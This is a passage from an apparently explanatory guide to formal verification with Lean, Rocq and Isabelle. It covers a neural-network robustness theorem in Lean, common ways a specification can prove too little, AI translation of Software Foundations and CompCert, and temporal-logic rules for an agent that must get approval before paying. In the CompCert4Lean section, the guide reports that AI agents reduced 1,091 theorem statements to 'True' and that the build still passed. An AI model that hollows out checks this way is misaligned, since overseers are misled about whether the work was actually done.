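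Sources agree more on what beginners find hard. *ProofBuddy* (2023) lists vague error messages, remembering the names of proof rules, installation problems, and moving between the proof assistant and pen-and-paper proofs. Experience does not remove every difficulty. In *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts who use the verification languages F* and Verus, participants found it hard to work without their own tools.

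*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let students check proofs with Lean without learning it. A student types a proof in ordinary language or uploads a photo of it. Language models translate each step into Lean, Lean checks the result, and the system translates Lean's output back into ordinary language. Steps that pass appear in green, and steps that fail appear in yellow with an explanation. The researchers studied how 23 participants used this feedback to revise their proofs, and also tried the system in a real course.

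Students using LeanSide don't have to deal with the syntax, but they still have to judge whether a statement matches what they meant. The system displays its interpretation of each step so that students can check it. It always shows assumptions in green, because students may assume whatever they like, so a green mark does not mean that an assumption belongs in the theorem. Someone still has to notice an assumption like `limit < level`, which made the tank theorem in the first section worthless.

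These studies do not establish how long it takes to become competent, and claims about this are mostly anecdotal. For example, *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), which came from a project that combined AI with Lean, reports that students adapted to the technology faster than senior members did, but notes that the group was small.

### Whether people should still learn to prove by hand

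AI can now solve most of the exercises in the first volume, and teachers have responded in different ways. The Rocq edition asks readers not to publish solutions, while the Lean edition includes them because anyone can generate their own. Ringer allows AI but strongly discourages it early in the course, and has students do every exercise in pairs. In Zurich, Bottoni and colleagues turned off the AI assistant GitHub Copilot during lessons because it made some exercises too easy.

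Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, doubt that most engineers need this training. They summarise two roundtables, in Singapore and New York, each with roughly 30 to 40 people from universities and companies. They argue that language models have largely automated the search for proofs, so the hard part is now finding the right specification. They think future engineers "need not" become experts in formal methods, but must understand specifications deeply enough to tell whether one captures what users want, partly by investigating cases where the specification, the tests and the code conflict. This is informed opinion, and the roundtables did not test whether people can learn to judge specifications without writing proofs.

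The main argument for learning to prove by hand is that this is how people learn to judge statements. Consider the fact about fractions behind the cubic proof in the previous section:

(a + c)/(b + d) ≤ max(a/b, c/d).

A learner who tries to prove this for all real numbers will get stuck, because it is false. If a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = −1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2. The failed attempt leads the learner to the missing condition that b and d must be positive.

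A statement that is too weak causes a different problem, because its proof succeeds. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Someone who writes the proof by hand has a good chance of noticing that the proof never mentions the input, but someone who receives a finished proof from an AI system may see only that Lean accepted it.

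Experienced users often have to revise their statements. *What's in a Proof?* cites a month-long study of Rocq users in which more than 75 per cent of proof attempts required changes to the original definitions or specifications. This is good evidence that attempting a proof exposes bad statements, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the attempt. An AI system could find the counterexample with d = −1 and report it in a sentence.

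People who have only read such reports may not know when to be suspicious. Some indirect evidence comes from programming. In a Brown University (2026) course on coding agents, a majority of students were concerned that they did not understand their own code, and most worried about lost learning if introductory courses adopted the agents. These worries do not measure what the students learned, but they are consistent with the case for writing some proofs unaided. That case is strongest for the first few dozen proofs, in which a learner finds out how statements go wrong, and much weaker for months of practice with routine steps that tactics or AI can now handle.

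### An order of study for three aims

Someone who mainly wants to read specifications can begin with the chapters of *Logical Foundations* on basics, induction and logic. *Software Foundations exercises*, part of a graduate course on systems verification, starts students on just these three. The chapter on properties defined by rules should come next, since many specifications take that form. The *Hoare Logic* volume in Lean or the matching chapters in Rocq should follow. Throughout, it helps to look for a useless program that meets each specification and a good program that fails it.

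Theorems about models involve real numbers and matrices, so *Mathematics in Lean* is a better goal for people who want to prove such theorems. They can start with the Natural Number Game, then work through *The Mechanics of Proof* if they have little experience of proofs. They can also read the early chapters of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* to learn what the goals and error messages mean. The inequality above, with its two missing conditions restored, would make a good first project. After that, they could try to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a model with only a few weights.

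Building verification tools takes the most preparation. A learner needs nearly all of *Logical Foundations*, including Imp, proofs as programs and automation, and then Hoare logic. After that, *Systems Verification* (Chajed, 2026) uses separation logic and Rocq to verify Go programs. *Formal Specification and Design Techniques* (2026), a course at the National University of Singapore, combines exercises from the *Hitchhiker's Guide* with two tools for Lean: Velvet, for imperative programs, and Veil, for distributed protocols. A learner could then write a small certificate checker and prove that it never accepts a bad certificate.

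## How much type theory a robustness theorem in Lean requires

Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* introduces dependent type theory before it teaches readers to prove anything. This can look like a long detour to a machine learning researcher, and a robustness theorem about a neural network is a good test of how much of the type theory is necessary. A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input can change its answer. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, so the theorem here covers a small region around one input, x₀.

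### The statement

A classifier with a single linear layer keeps the arithmetic short. For each class, it multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. Its answer is the class with the highest score. With Mathlib, the definition of a score and the statement of the theorem look like this:

```lean
def score {n m : ℕ} (W : Fin m → Fin n → ℝ) (b : Fin m → ℝ)
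    (x : Fin n → ℝ) (c : Fin m) : ℝ :=
  (∑ i, W c i * x i) + b c

theorem robust {n m : ℕ} (W : Fin m → Fin n → ℝ) (b : Fin m → ℝ)
    (x₀ : Fin n → ℝ) (ε : ℝ) (k j : Fin m)
    (margin : ε * (∑ i, |W k i - W j i|) < score W b x₀ k - score W b x₀ j) :
    ∀ x : Fin n → ℝ, (∀ i, |x i - x₀ i| ≤ ε) →
      score W b x j < score W b x k
```

The theorem's first line introduces the number of inputs n, the number of classes m, the weights `W` and the biases `b`. `Fin n` is the type of natural numbers below n, so a value of type `Fin n → ℝ` assigns a real number to each of n positions, which makes it a vector of length n. `W k i` is the weight of input i for class k.

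The second line introduces the input x₀, the largest allowed change ε, and two classes k and j. The third line is the assumption `margin`, which says that at x₀, class k leads class j by more than ε times the total difference between their weights. The last two lines state the conclusion that, for every input x, if each coordinate of x is within ε of the same coordinate of x₀, then class j scores lower than class k.

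Moving from x₀ to x changes the lead of class k by

Σᵢ (W(k, i) − W(j, i)) · (x(i) − x₀(i)),

and each term is at least −ε·|W(k, i) − W(j, i)|, so the lead stays positive. Suppose there are two pixels, class k has weights 2 and 1, class j has weights −1 and 1, and there are no biases. At x₀ = (1, 1) the scores are 3 and 0. The weights differ by 3 and 0, so with ε = 0.8 the lead can shrink by at most 2.4, and class k still wins by 0.6.

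In *TorchLean*, a Lean library for defining, running and verifying neural networks, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version that also works for deeper networks. It requires a lower bound on the right class's score to be higher than an upper bound on every other score. They applied it, with ε = 0.02, to a linear classifier for handwritten digits with 64 inputs. The classifier got 349 of 360 test images right, and Lean certified 318 of them as robust.

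Bounding each score separately can fail to certify some robust inputs. In the two-pixel example, class k can fall to 0.6 and class j can rise to 1.6, so the test fails. But those extremes occur at different inputs, much like the separate minima in the compact proofs.

### Proofs as functions, and what the brackets mean

As with the tank theorem, the statement of `robust` is a type, and its proof is a function that returns a proof of the conclusion. The conclusion is also a function type. A function of this type takes an input x and a proof that x is close to x₀, and returns a proof that class j scores lower than class k at x. This is why the same arrow appears in `Fin n → ℝ` and before the final inequality.

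A proof of `robust` can therefore start with `intro x close`, which names those two arguments, and then prove the inequality for that `x`. Anyone can then apply `robust` to a particular image as they would any other function. False statements are types too. *Notes on Lean* gives the example `1 = 0`, which Lean accepts as a proposition although nobody can construct a value of that type.

`Fin n → ℝ` is a dependent type because it contains the number `n`. If `W` has 64 columns and the image `x` has 65 pixels, Lean rejects the expression `score W b x k` before any proof begins. George and colleagues built TorchLean around this feature. Every array's shape is part of its type, so nobody can define a network whose layers have incompatible shapes. They point out that shape errors are among the most common bugs in deep learning. Putting shapes in types also shortens theorems, which no longer need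 assumptions that the shapes match.

Curly brackets mark implicit arguments, which Lean works out from the rest of the expression. Calls to `score` can leave out n because the type of `x` already contains it. Square brackets mark type classes, which are lists of operations, and often laws, that a type must have. Mathlib has already set up the classes for the real numbers, so `robust` can use `+` and `≤` without naming any classes. A version for other number systems would have to begin with something like `{R : Type} [Field R] [LinearOrder R] [IsStrictOrderedRing R]`.

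TorchLean has a class called `Context` for the operations a network needs, such as addition, comparison and exponentials. The same definition of a network can then run on exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. Theorems don't transfer as easily between these number types. The proof of `robust` regroups a sum, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. George and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who used rounding errors to refute robustness claims.

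Square brackets in a Lean theorem can be read as assumptions. Another TorchLean class represents the assumption that the deployed machine's arithmetic matches the library's formal model of it. A theorem with that class in its brackets applies only to machines where this holds, and Lean cannot inspect the machine to check.

### When equal sizes do not fit

Suppose a robot's software puts any extra sensor readings in front of the camera's n pixels. Mathlib's `Fin.append` joins vectors of lengths p and q into one of length p + q. If the robot has no extra sensors, the network still won't accept the result:

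```lean
variable {n : ℕ} (net : (Fin n → ℝ) → ℝ)
  (pixels : Fin n → ℝ) (extra : Fin 0 → ℝ)

#check net (Fin.append pixels extra)   -- accepted: the length is n + 0
#check net (Fin.append extra pixels)   -- rejected: the length is 0 + n
```

The reason is the definition of addition on natural numbers:

n + 0 = n

n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

The second number determines which line Lean uses. In n + 0 it is 0, so the sum reduces to n. In 0 + n it is a variable, which could be zero or larger, so neither line applies and the computation gets stuck. Sums of actual numbers still compute, so 0 + 64 reduces to 64.

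Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean's type checker can match them automatically by unfolding definitions and computing. A propositional equality is a statement that somebody has to prove, such as `0 + n = n`, which takes a short induction on `n`. When `n` is 0, both sides compute to 0. For `n + 1`, the left side computes to `(0 + n) + 1`, and the induction hypothesis turns this into `n + 1`.

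The type checker does not search for proofs like this one. The book *Functional Programming in Lean* calls this a division of labour between people and machines. Lean keeps definitional equality limited so that an algorithm can check it. No algorithm can decide propositional equality in general, but Lean can check a proof that someone supplies.

Beginners can run into type errors while stating a theorem, before they have proved anything. In *Lean won't let me write proposition due to type error*, aron (2025) wanted to prove that joining an empty vector to the front of another vector leaves it unchanged. Lean rejected the statement itself because one side had length 0 + n and the other had length n. aron did not understand why Lean rejected this but allowed nonsense like 1 = 0. Kyle Miller explained that 1 = 0 is false but still makes sense as an equation because both sides are natural numbers,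 whereas Lean treated the two sides of aron's equation as having different types. Another reply noted that Lean accepts the statement if the empty vector is joined to the end instead.

It normally doesn't matter which argument an addition function examines first, but it does once the function appears in a type. If Lean's developers changed the definition to examine the other argument first, addition would still give the same answers, but Lean would reject the line it now accepts in the robot example and accept the one it now rejects.

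The most direct repair is a cast, a function that takes a proof that two lengths are equal and changes the vector's type to match. The cast stays in the expression, and later proofs need extra lemmas to remove it.

A second remedy is to index vectors by an arbitrary finite type instead of a number, as Mathlib does for matrices. The weights then have type `Class → Input → ℝ`, and the theorem includes `[Fintype Input]`, which assumes that `Input` is finite. To combine sensors and pixels, the user takes `Sensor ⊕ Pixel` as the input type, which contains every sensor and every pixel. The user never adds lengths, so Lean has no numerical sum to get stuck on.

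A formalization can also keep sizes out of types entirely. The input becomes a list of any length, and `x.length = n` becomes an ordinary assumption that tactics can use. *Functional Programming in Lean* recommends explicit propositions of this kind in most cases and says that idiomatic Lean code does not often build sizes into datatypes. TorchLean puts shapes in types, but a library of network layers has more to gain from this than most projects do. The TorchLean paper also says that flat arrays would fill its proofs with index arithmetic.

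### True statements that prove too little

A size mismatch at least produces an error, but a statement can pass the type checker and have a valid proof while meaning much less than its author intended.

A number without a stated type can weaken a robustness theorem. According to Lean's textbook, Lean treats a numeral as a natural number when nothing else determines its type. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so `def eps := 1 / 2` sets `eps` to 0. A theorem that uses `eps` as the radius in `robust` then covers only the input x₀.

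Subtraction can cause a worse problem in networks that use whole-number scores, as some do to save computation. If s(k) and s(j) are natural numbers and the conclusion is `0 ≤ s k - s j`, every network satisfies it, because subtraction stops at zero, as it did in the tank theorem. For example, if class k scores 2 and class j scores 3, then 2 − 3 = 0 and the conclusion holds.

Division by zero also gives 0 in Lean. It might seem tidier to divide the `margin` assumption by the sum of the weight differences:

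ε < (score(x₀, k) − score(x₀, j)) / Σᵢ |W(k, i) − W(j, i)|

If two classes have the same weights but different biases, and class k leads at x₀, then it leads by the same amount everywhere, so the classifier is robust for any ε. But the right side of the new assumption is 0, so ε has to be negative. No input is within a negative distance of x₀, so the theorem is still true but covers no inputs in this case.

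The convention that x / 0 = 0 does more harm in a conclusion. "Class j scores at most half as much as class k" could become `s j / s k ≤ 1 / 2`, with real-number scores. A network that gives class j a score of 10 and class k a score of 0 satisfies this, because 10 / 0 is 0. Logarithms have a similar problem. A common training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. Mathlib defines log 0 as 0, so a classifier that gives the right answer probability 0 gets a loss of 0, the best possible. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in Lean test problems, warns that unguarded denominators can make a goal trivial or a false statement provable.

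There are good reasons for these conventions. The obvious alternative is to require a proof that the denominator is nonzero whenever someone writes a fraction. Another is to use a logic in which statements can be undefined as well as true or false. Paulson, who created Isabelle, rejects this second option in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (2021) because users would have to give up classical logic. Rocq users defend the same conventions in *Division and Mod by 0*. The conventions don't make any proof invalid. The rule (a / b) · b = a still requires b ≠ 0, but (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c needs no condition.

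This defence works well for mathematicians, who usually prove a lemma to use it in another proof. If the lemma is too weak, that proof will probably fail. But a safety specification may be the last statement, with no later proof to expose the mistake.

Contradictory assumptions, like the pair in the tank example, are just as hard to spot. Suppose a theorem assumes that every pixel lies between 0 and 1, but the images use a scale from 0 to 255. If x₀ has a pixel at 200 and ε is 2, no input within ε of x₀ has every pixel between 0 and 1, so the theorem holds for any network. A second theorem showing that x₀ meets all the assumptions about x guards against this. For `robust`, this requires only `0 ≤ ε`.

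AI systems make such mistakes too. *FormalRx* (2026), which catalogues errors in AI-written Lean statements, has categories for truncated subtraction and division, and for errors in positivity conditions, bounds and domains. But a missing condition is not always an error. `robust` doesn't assume that k and j are different classes, and it doesn't need to, because if they are the same, `margin` becomes 0 < 0, which is false.

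### Three levels of knowledge

| Who | Type theory needed | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of statements | "For all" and the arrow, `Fin n`, the types of numbers, what each bracket means, the conventions for subtraction and division | Judging whether `robust` makes the intended claim |
| Daily user | Propositions as types, induction, the two kinds of equality, casts, how Lean finds type classes | Proving `robust` and combining it with theorems about other layers |
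| Author of kernels or tactics | Universe levels, the rules for inductive types, normalisation | Building and checking the tools |

Most of what readers need is close to ordinary mathematical notation. *In Further Praise of Dependent Types* (2020) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that mathematicians use dependent types "even though they don't know they are using dependent types". A space of n-dimensional vectors is an everyday example. The rest of what readers need is specific to Lean, and mathematical training doesn't cover it.

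Daily users need the second row because the errors they see are about types. They also meet some of the third row indirectly, since definitional equality can be slow to check and its error messages may refer to the internals of functions the user never wrote. Most users can still leave the theory behind the kernel, such as universe levels, for later. ℕ has type `Type`, which has type `Type 1`, which has type `Type 2`, and so on. Lean's textbook calls this "one of the most subtle aspects of Lean's typing system", yet it doesn't appear in `robust`. The rules for inductive types determine which new datatypes Lean allows and how to do induction on them. Normalisation means computing an expression until no step remains, and people who write kernels have to know when this works.

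Some experienced users think even the second row isn't worth the trouble. *Why dependent type theory?*, a mailing-list debate, began when a user wanted to justify choosing dependent types and could think of only two reasons, "it's fun" and "lots of people do it". In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) says he worked with them for years and that Isabelle began as an implementation of a dependent type theory. He later turned to higher-order logic, in which types cannot mention numbers. When he led a project to formalise advanced mathematics in Isabelle, he expected to reach material that this simpler logic could not handle. His team never did, even when they formalised Grothendieck schemes, an advanced structure from algebraic geometry. He reports that critics then stopped calling dependent types necessary and started saying that they give nicer proofs, but he thinks the critics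 never showed this. Several people have also told him that using dependent types well depends on knowing when to avoid them.

Others think the simpler logic has limits. In *Why dependent type theory?*, one participant conjectured that Isabelle cannot handle whole areas of mathematics and challenged its users to define the Picard group of a scheme. Another pointed out that no proof assistant had this definition yet, and conceded that type classes and "4 or 5 different types of brackets" are not selling points for Lean and Rocq.

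`robust` is a good example for Paulson's side because its inputs are indexed by a finite type, so no type in the theorem contains a number. Isabelle's libraries use much the same device, which Paulson credits to John Harrison. Dependent types are more useful when sizes vary within a theorem, as in a claim about networks with any number of layers of different widths. In *Poor man's dependent types for Isabelle/HOL*, Unruh finds that working without them is often easier but sometimes leads to dead ends. One of his examples is the statement that for every prime p there is a field with p elements, where the type of the field's elements would have to depend on p.

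## A textbook translated by AI and the choice between Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

A researcher who learns one proof assistant may later need a library or verified program that exists only in another. In February 2026 the company Theorem Labs published lf-lean, a test of whether AI can translate such material. AI systems translated all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, the first volume of the *Software Foundations* textbook, from Rocq to Lean. Each translation comes with a machine-checked proof that it is equivalent to the original. lf-lean covers definitions and theorem statements but leaves out most of the textbook's proofs. Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, also led lf-lean.

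### One specification for 1,276 translations

Normally, a person would have to write a specification for each translation to check it. Theorem Labs instead wrote a program, rocq-dove, that reads any piece of Rocq code and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. An AI system writes the Lean version, an existing tool converts it back into Rocq, and the AI system proves in Rocq that the result matches the original.

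The definition of "matches" starts with datatypes. Types A and B match if there are functions to and from that undo each other:

from(to(a)) = a and to(from(b)) = b.

A value a then matches b if to(a) = b, and two functions match if they send matching inputs to matching outputs.

Theorem statements need more care because any two true statements imply each other. If a translation only had to be equivalent to the original, `True` would count as a translation of "my compiler is correct" whenever the compiler was correct. rocq-dove therefore requires the parts of a statement to match as well as the whole. Suppose the original theorem is that double(n) is even for every n. The translation needs its own version of "even", and the AI system must prove that the two versions agree on every number, including the odd ones. If the Lean version of "even" were true of every number, the proof would fail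 at 1.

A person has to check this definition only once, and it then covers every statement in the book. Theorem Labs suggests similar generators for optimising and refactoring code. In all these tasks the old code serves as the specification for the new code. A new AI system usually has no old code that can specify its safety requirements, so somebody still has to write them.

A proof of equivalence also preserves any mistake in the original. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark that requires AI systems to prove their Lean specifications equivalent to reference versions. They found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The risk is small for a textbook that students have worked through for years, but larger for a new specification.

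### What the company's figures measure

AI systems translated 1,237 of the 1,276 statements without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very difficult and held up the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the AI systems then finished the rest. More than 90 per cent of the statements build on earlier ones, so the team gave the models the earlier translations that had already passed the check. No model succeeded when it tried to translate more than nine of these dependencies at once.

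Theorem Labs compares the 15 hours, or about two person-days, with an estimated 2.75 person-years for the same work by hand. The estimate allows three months for writing 25,000 lines of Lean, at 100,000 lines a year, and 2.5 years for the proofs, based on a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year in past projects. Theorem Labs says it applied this median rate to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. The 2.5 years roughly fits the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements. The past projects included compilers and operating systems, which may be a poor guide to textbook exercises. The 15 hours exclude building rocq-dove and the software that ran the AI systems.

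*Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026), which announced the results, gives totals of about 60,000 lines of Lean and 720,000 lines of Rocq. These totals include duplicates, because the dataset contains 3,018 translations of the 1,276 statements. Theorem Labs estimates that removing the duplicates leaves 25,000 lines of Lean and 215,000 lines of Rocq proof. Gross also warned that the strict test pushes models to copy the structure of the Rocq code, which makes the Lean less idiomatic. Students are probably better off with the separate *Software Foundations in Lean*.

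On Hacker News, the user ngruhn asked whether the result Theorem Labs announced was impressive, since *Logical Foundations* is "just a Rocq tutorial with the basics". Another reader replied that the achievement was the method of checking the translations. Both have a point. Theorem Labs concedes that textbook problems are not real-world software and that the models had probably seen the book in training. It rightly argues that proving a translation correct is a different task from proving the original theorem, but the material was still short and unusually well organised.

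### Translation beyond the textbook

Other studies report very different success rates. In *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025), Viennot, Baudart and colleagues used language models to translate 478 of 488 mathematical problem statements into Rocq. The models saw each problem in English, Lean and Isabelle, and in the last stage they also received feedback on failed attempts. Experts checked 150 translations and found three errors. At that rate, about ten of the 478 would be wrong.

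Proofs are harder to translate between proof assistants than statements are. In *Babel-formal* (2025), Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau used proof terms to translate proofs between Lean and Rocq. They trained models to reconstruct each system's proof scripts from its proof terms. When the definitions match, the two systems produce comparable terms, so a model trained on Rocq can write a Rocq script from a Lean term. The method worked best when combined with direct translation by GPT-5, but the benchmark had only 14 files.

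*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) is a broader test of translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Each model had one attempt and no feedback. The best model, GPT-5.5, translated 29.1 per cent of statement files and 10.5 per cent of proof files. For proofs, it succeeded on 29.7 per cent of self-contained files but only 5.2 per cent of files from real libraries. A proof that relies on a library lemma needs an equivalent lemma in the other system, which may have a different form or may not exist. Whether the two systems shared a logic made little difference.

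AI agents that can run the proof assistant and correct their own mistakes achieve much more. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how one expert and many agents working in parallel moved the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The original has 149,000 lines of Rocq. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. The expert sent them 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction.

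However, the first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, the same failure that rocq-dove's definition rules out. The build had still succeeded because its main file imported none of the translated modules. Other agents discovered the problem by comparing the Lean code with the Rocq source. Auditing and repairing the translated definitions and statements used about 59 per cent of the project's recorded tokens (units of text that the models read or wrote), more than twice as many as automated proof search.

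In a later error, the translation dropped two assumptions from a theorem about floating-point numbers, which made it false. Agents discovered this when they tried to prove the theorem and found a counterexample. If the translation had instead made the statement too weak, the proof would have succeeded without revealing the error.

Wang and colleagues have no proof that the two versions are equivalent. They rely on the audits and on tests in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs. The tests cover the compiler's behaviour but not the theorems about it. In the final audit round, 25 of the project's 166 units lacked an accepted result, and the expert waived the remaining planned checks. Users can reduce their risk by focusing their review on the final theorem and the definitions of C and assembly language behind it, since the guarantee does not depend on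 the intermediate languages matching. This requires someone who can read both Rocq and Lean.

### What each system offers

| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Dependent types | Dependent types | Simple types |
| Automation | `grind`, and tactics written in Lean | Hammers, and tactics written in Ltac | Sledgehammer |
| Mathematics | Mathlib | Mathematical Components, Flocq | Archive of Formal Proofs |
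| Program verification | Aeneas, ports of Iris and CompCert | CompCert, Iris | seL4 |
| Running code | Lean's own compiler | Extraction to OCaml | Generated Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala |

Lean and Rocq, the two dependently typed systems, differ in ways that affect safety work. In Rocq, users can define an infinite sequence of events as data, which helps with programs meant to run forever. Wang and colleagues found that Lean 4.33 supports infinite predicates but not infinite data, so they represented each sequence as a function from natural numbers to events. They then had to show that CompCert's arguments still worked.

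Isabelle's best-known automation is Sledgehammer, which passes a goal to outside theorem provers and SMT solvers, as *On the Formalization of Network Topology Matrices in HOL* (2026) describes. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gave an AI agent access to Sledgehammer and a search tool for existing facts. Rocq also has tools of this kind, called hammers, and *Lean-Auto* (Qian, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides an interface between Lean and outside provers.

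Lean makes it easier for users to write their own automation because its tactics are ordinary Lean programs. This was one reason de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues rebuilt Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, in Lean (*Iris in Lean*, 2026). In their proof that a quicksort program works, the `grind` tactic handled the tedious step of showing that the sorted pieces combine into a sorted version of the original list.

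They also wanted access to Mathlib, which has nearly 2.5 million lines of mathematics, much of it with no counterpart in Rocq. They used it to build a logic for programs that make random choices. Isabelle is also strong in analysis. Rocq has Flocq, a mature library for floating-point arithmetic. Lean's built-in floating-point model merges the different "not a number" values, which CompCert has to tell apart, and Wang and colleagues also had to prove missing facts about rounding. Researchers proving properties of a network's rounded arithmetic could run into similar gaps.

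Rocq has a longer record in program verification than Lean, the other dependently typed system. Dozens of people have worked on Rocq's version of Iris for more than a decade. Lean is catching up quickly. By August 2026 the core of Iris was available in Lean apart from one experimental feature, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. Isabelle was used to verify the seL4 operating-system kernel.

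People who run verified Rocq code must trust the extraction to OCaml and the OCaml compiler, just as Lean users must trust the compilers that process their code. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) points out that code generated by Isabelle can have the same gap between exact and rounded arithmetic as the compact proofs.

Mathlib gives AI developers a large body of Lean proofs to train on, and there is some evidence that AI agents now work better in Lean. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve each of the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert while keeping its correctness theorem. On a set of small tests, programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran 11.7 per cent faster than with the original compiler, while those compiled with the improved Rocq version ran 2.3 per cent faster. The agent also added three new optimisations with proofs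 in Lean and none in Rocq. But this was one run in each system, and the two codebases differ in more than their language.

AI can be very useful in Rocq too. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof that an AI assistant wrote in days with human guidance. A closely related proof had taken human experts months.

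*AIProver* (2026) describes Lean's community as large, active and growing rapidly. The effect on jobs is less clear. Theorem Labs was hiring when it published lf-lean, a project that needed both Lean and Rocq, so at least one employer can use people who know more than one system.

### Neural networks and learning theory

Lean has the broadest library for neural networks, TorchLean. Developers usually export a PyTorch model to another format before they verify it. If the export changes a detail such as padding, the verifier may certify a different network from the one that runs. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, avoids this by using a single Lean definition of the network to run, train and verify it. Outside tools can supply bounds on the network's outputs, which TorchLean checks against the same definition. A theorem also shows that backpropagation computes the correct derivatives for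 the networks it supports, but the fast code for graphics processors remains unverified.

George and colleagues also mention Isabelle tools by Brucker and Stell for importing trained feedforward networks and proving safety or correctness properties of them. Other work in Isabelle is more theoretical. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) proves that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region (the universal approximation theorem). This does not show that training will find such a network. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* defines a training loss and its derivative in Isabelle, proves properties of them and generates code from the definitions.

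*Vehicle* (2024) provides a language for safety claims about things such as a car's distance from the edge of the road. A neural network verifier deals only with the numbers that enter and leave the network, so Vehicle links the verifier to Agda, another dependently typed proof assistant.

Learning theory is about how well a trained model will do on new data. Consider a classifier that answers "yes" to numbers up to a threshold θ. A simple learner uses the largest "yes" example it has seen as its own threshold, so it makes mistakes only between that example and θ. For it to be wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs, all n training examples must have missed a band just below θ that contains a fraction ε of the inputs. The probability of this is

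(1 − ε)ⁿ,

or about 0.6 per cent for ε = 0.05 and n = 100.

*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) cites a Lean proof of a result of this kind, published by Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues in 2021. The argument above leaves out the case where the inputs cluster on a few values, when there may be no band that contains exactly a fraction ε of them. A formal proof has to handle that case, which is much easier with a good library of probability theory. In Rocq, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart's MLCert (2019) proves bounds on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training examples.

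### Choosing by task

Choosing the wrong proof assistant matters less when translation is easy, especially for a mature project that a team has the resources to audit. Translation helps less when someone is proving a new theorem and needs the right lemmas today, so the choice still depends on the task.

Lean is the best default for probability and analysis because of Mathlib. Isabelle is a good alternative for people who prefer Sledgehammer and whose theorems do not need types that depend on numbers.

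Lean is also the best starting point for proofs about network weights, since TorchLean already provides the layers, bounds and certificate checks. Projects whose proofs depend on exact rounding might instead choose Rocq for its Flocq library. Work on compact proofs might also need a different system, because short proofs must be quick to check. Gross and his colleagues suggested the logic behind Isabelle for this reason.

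Rocq is still the safer choice for new verified systems code if the project needs Iris and the many tools built on it. Lean makes more sense for Rust programs that Aeneas can translate, and perhaps for teams that expect AI agents to write most of the proofs.

It is normally best to extend an existing verified kernel or compiler in the system its developers use, which is Isabelle for seL4 and Rocq for CompCert. A port to another system can fall behind as the original changes. To deal with this, De Medeiros and colleagues link each Lean declaration to its Rocq counterpart, and an automatic check opens a bug report when the links go out of date. The check detects missing or renamed declarations, but a person or an AI system still has to update the Lean code.

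## Specifications for an agent that must get approval

Even a short safety requirement can be hard to translate into logic. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company might be allowed to pay only after approval. A model checker needs this rule written in temporal logic, and the most obvious translation lets the agent pay any number of times after a single approval.

### From a sentence to a formula

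Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces, which are sequences of steps. At each step, some basic facts are true and the rest are false. This specification needs only two facts. The fact `pay` is true at any step where the agent makes a payment, and `approved` is true at any step where a manager gives approval. LTL combines such facts using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if ... then" (→) and operators for time.

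| Formula | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| X a (next) | a is true at the next step |
| F a (eventually) | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a (always) | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b (until) | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |
| a W b (weak until) | a U b is true, or a stays true forever |
| Y a (yesterday) | there is a previous step, and a was true at it |
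| a S b (since) | b is true now or was true earlier, and a has been true at every step since |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step.

The rule sounds like "no payment until approval", but ¬pay U approved is too strict. It requires an approval to arrive eventually, so an agent that never gets approval breaks the rule even if it never pays. Weak until removes that demand:

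¬pay W approved

The formula is true of the trace approve, pay, pay, because `approved` is true at the first step and there is no earlier step at which the agent could have paid. Later steps can't change this, so the formula allows any number of further payments. The English sentence is ambiguous, since "after approval" could mean one approval for each payment or one for all of them. The company presumably wants the first.

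The repair makes every payment look back:

G(pay → Y(¬pay S approved))

The agent may pay only if an approval came at an earlier step and it has not paid since that approval. On the same trace, the payment at step 2 satisfies this rule because the approval came at step 1. The payment at step 3 violates it because the agent already paid at step 2 and has had no new approval.

The next table compares the three formulas on short traces, after which nothing more happens.

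| Trace | ¬pay U approved | ¬pay W approved | G(pay → Y(¬pay S approved)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing at all | rejects | accepts | accepts |
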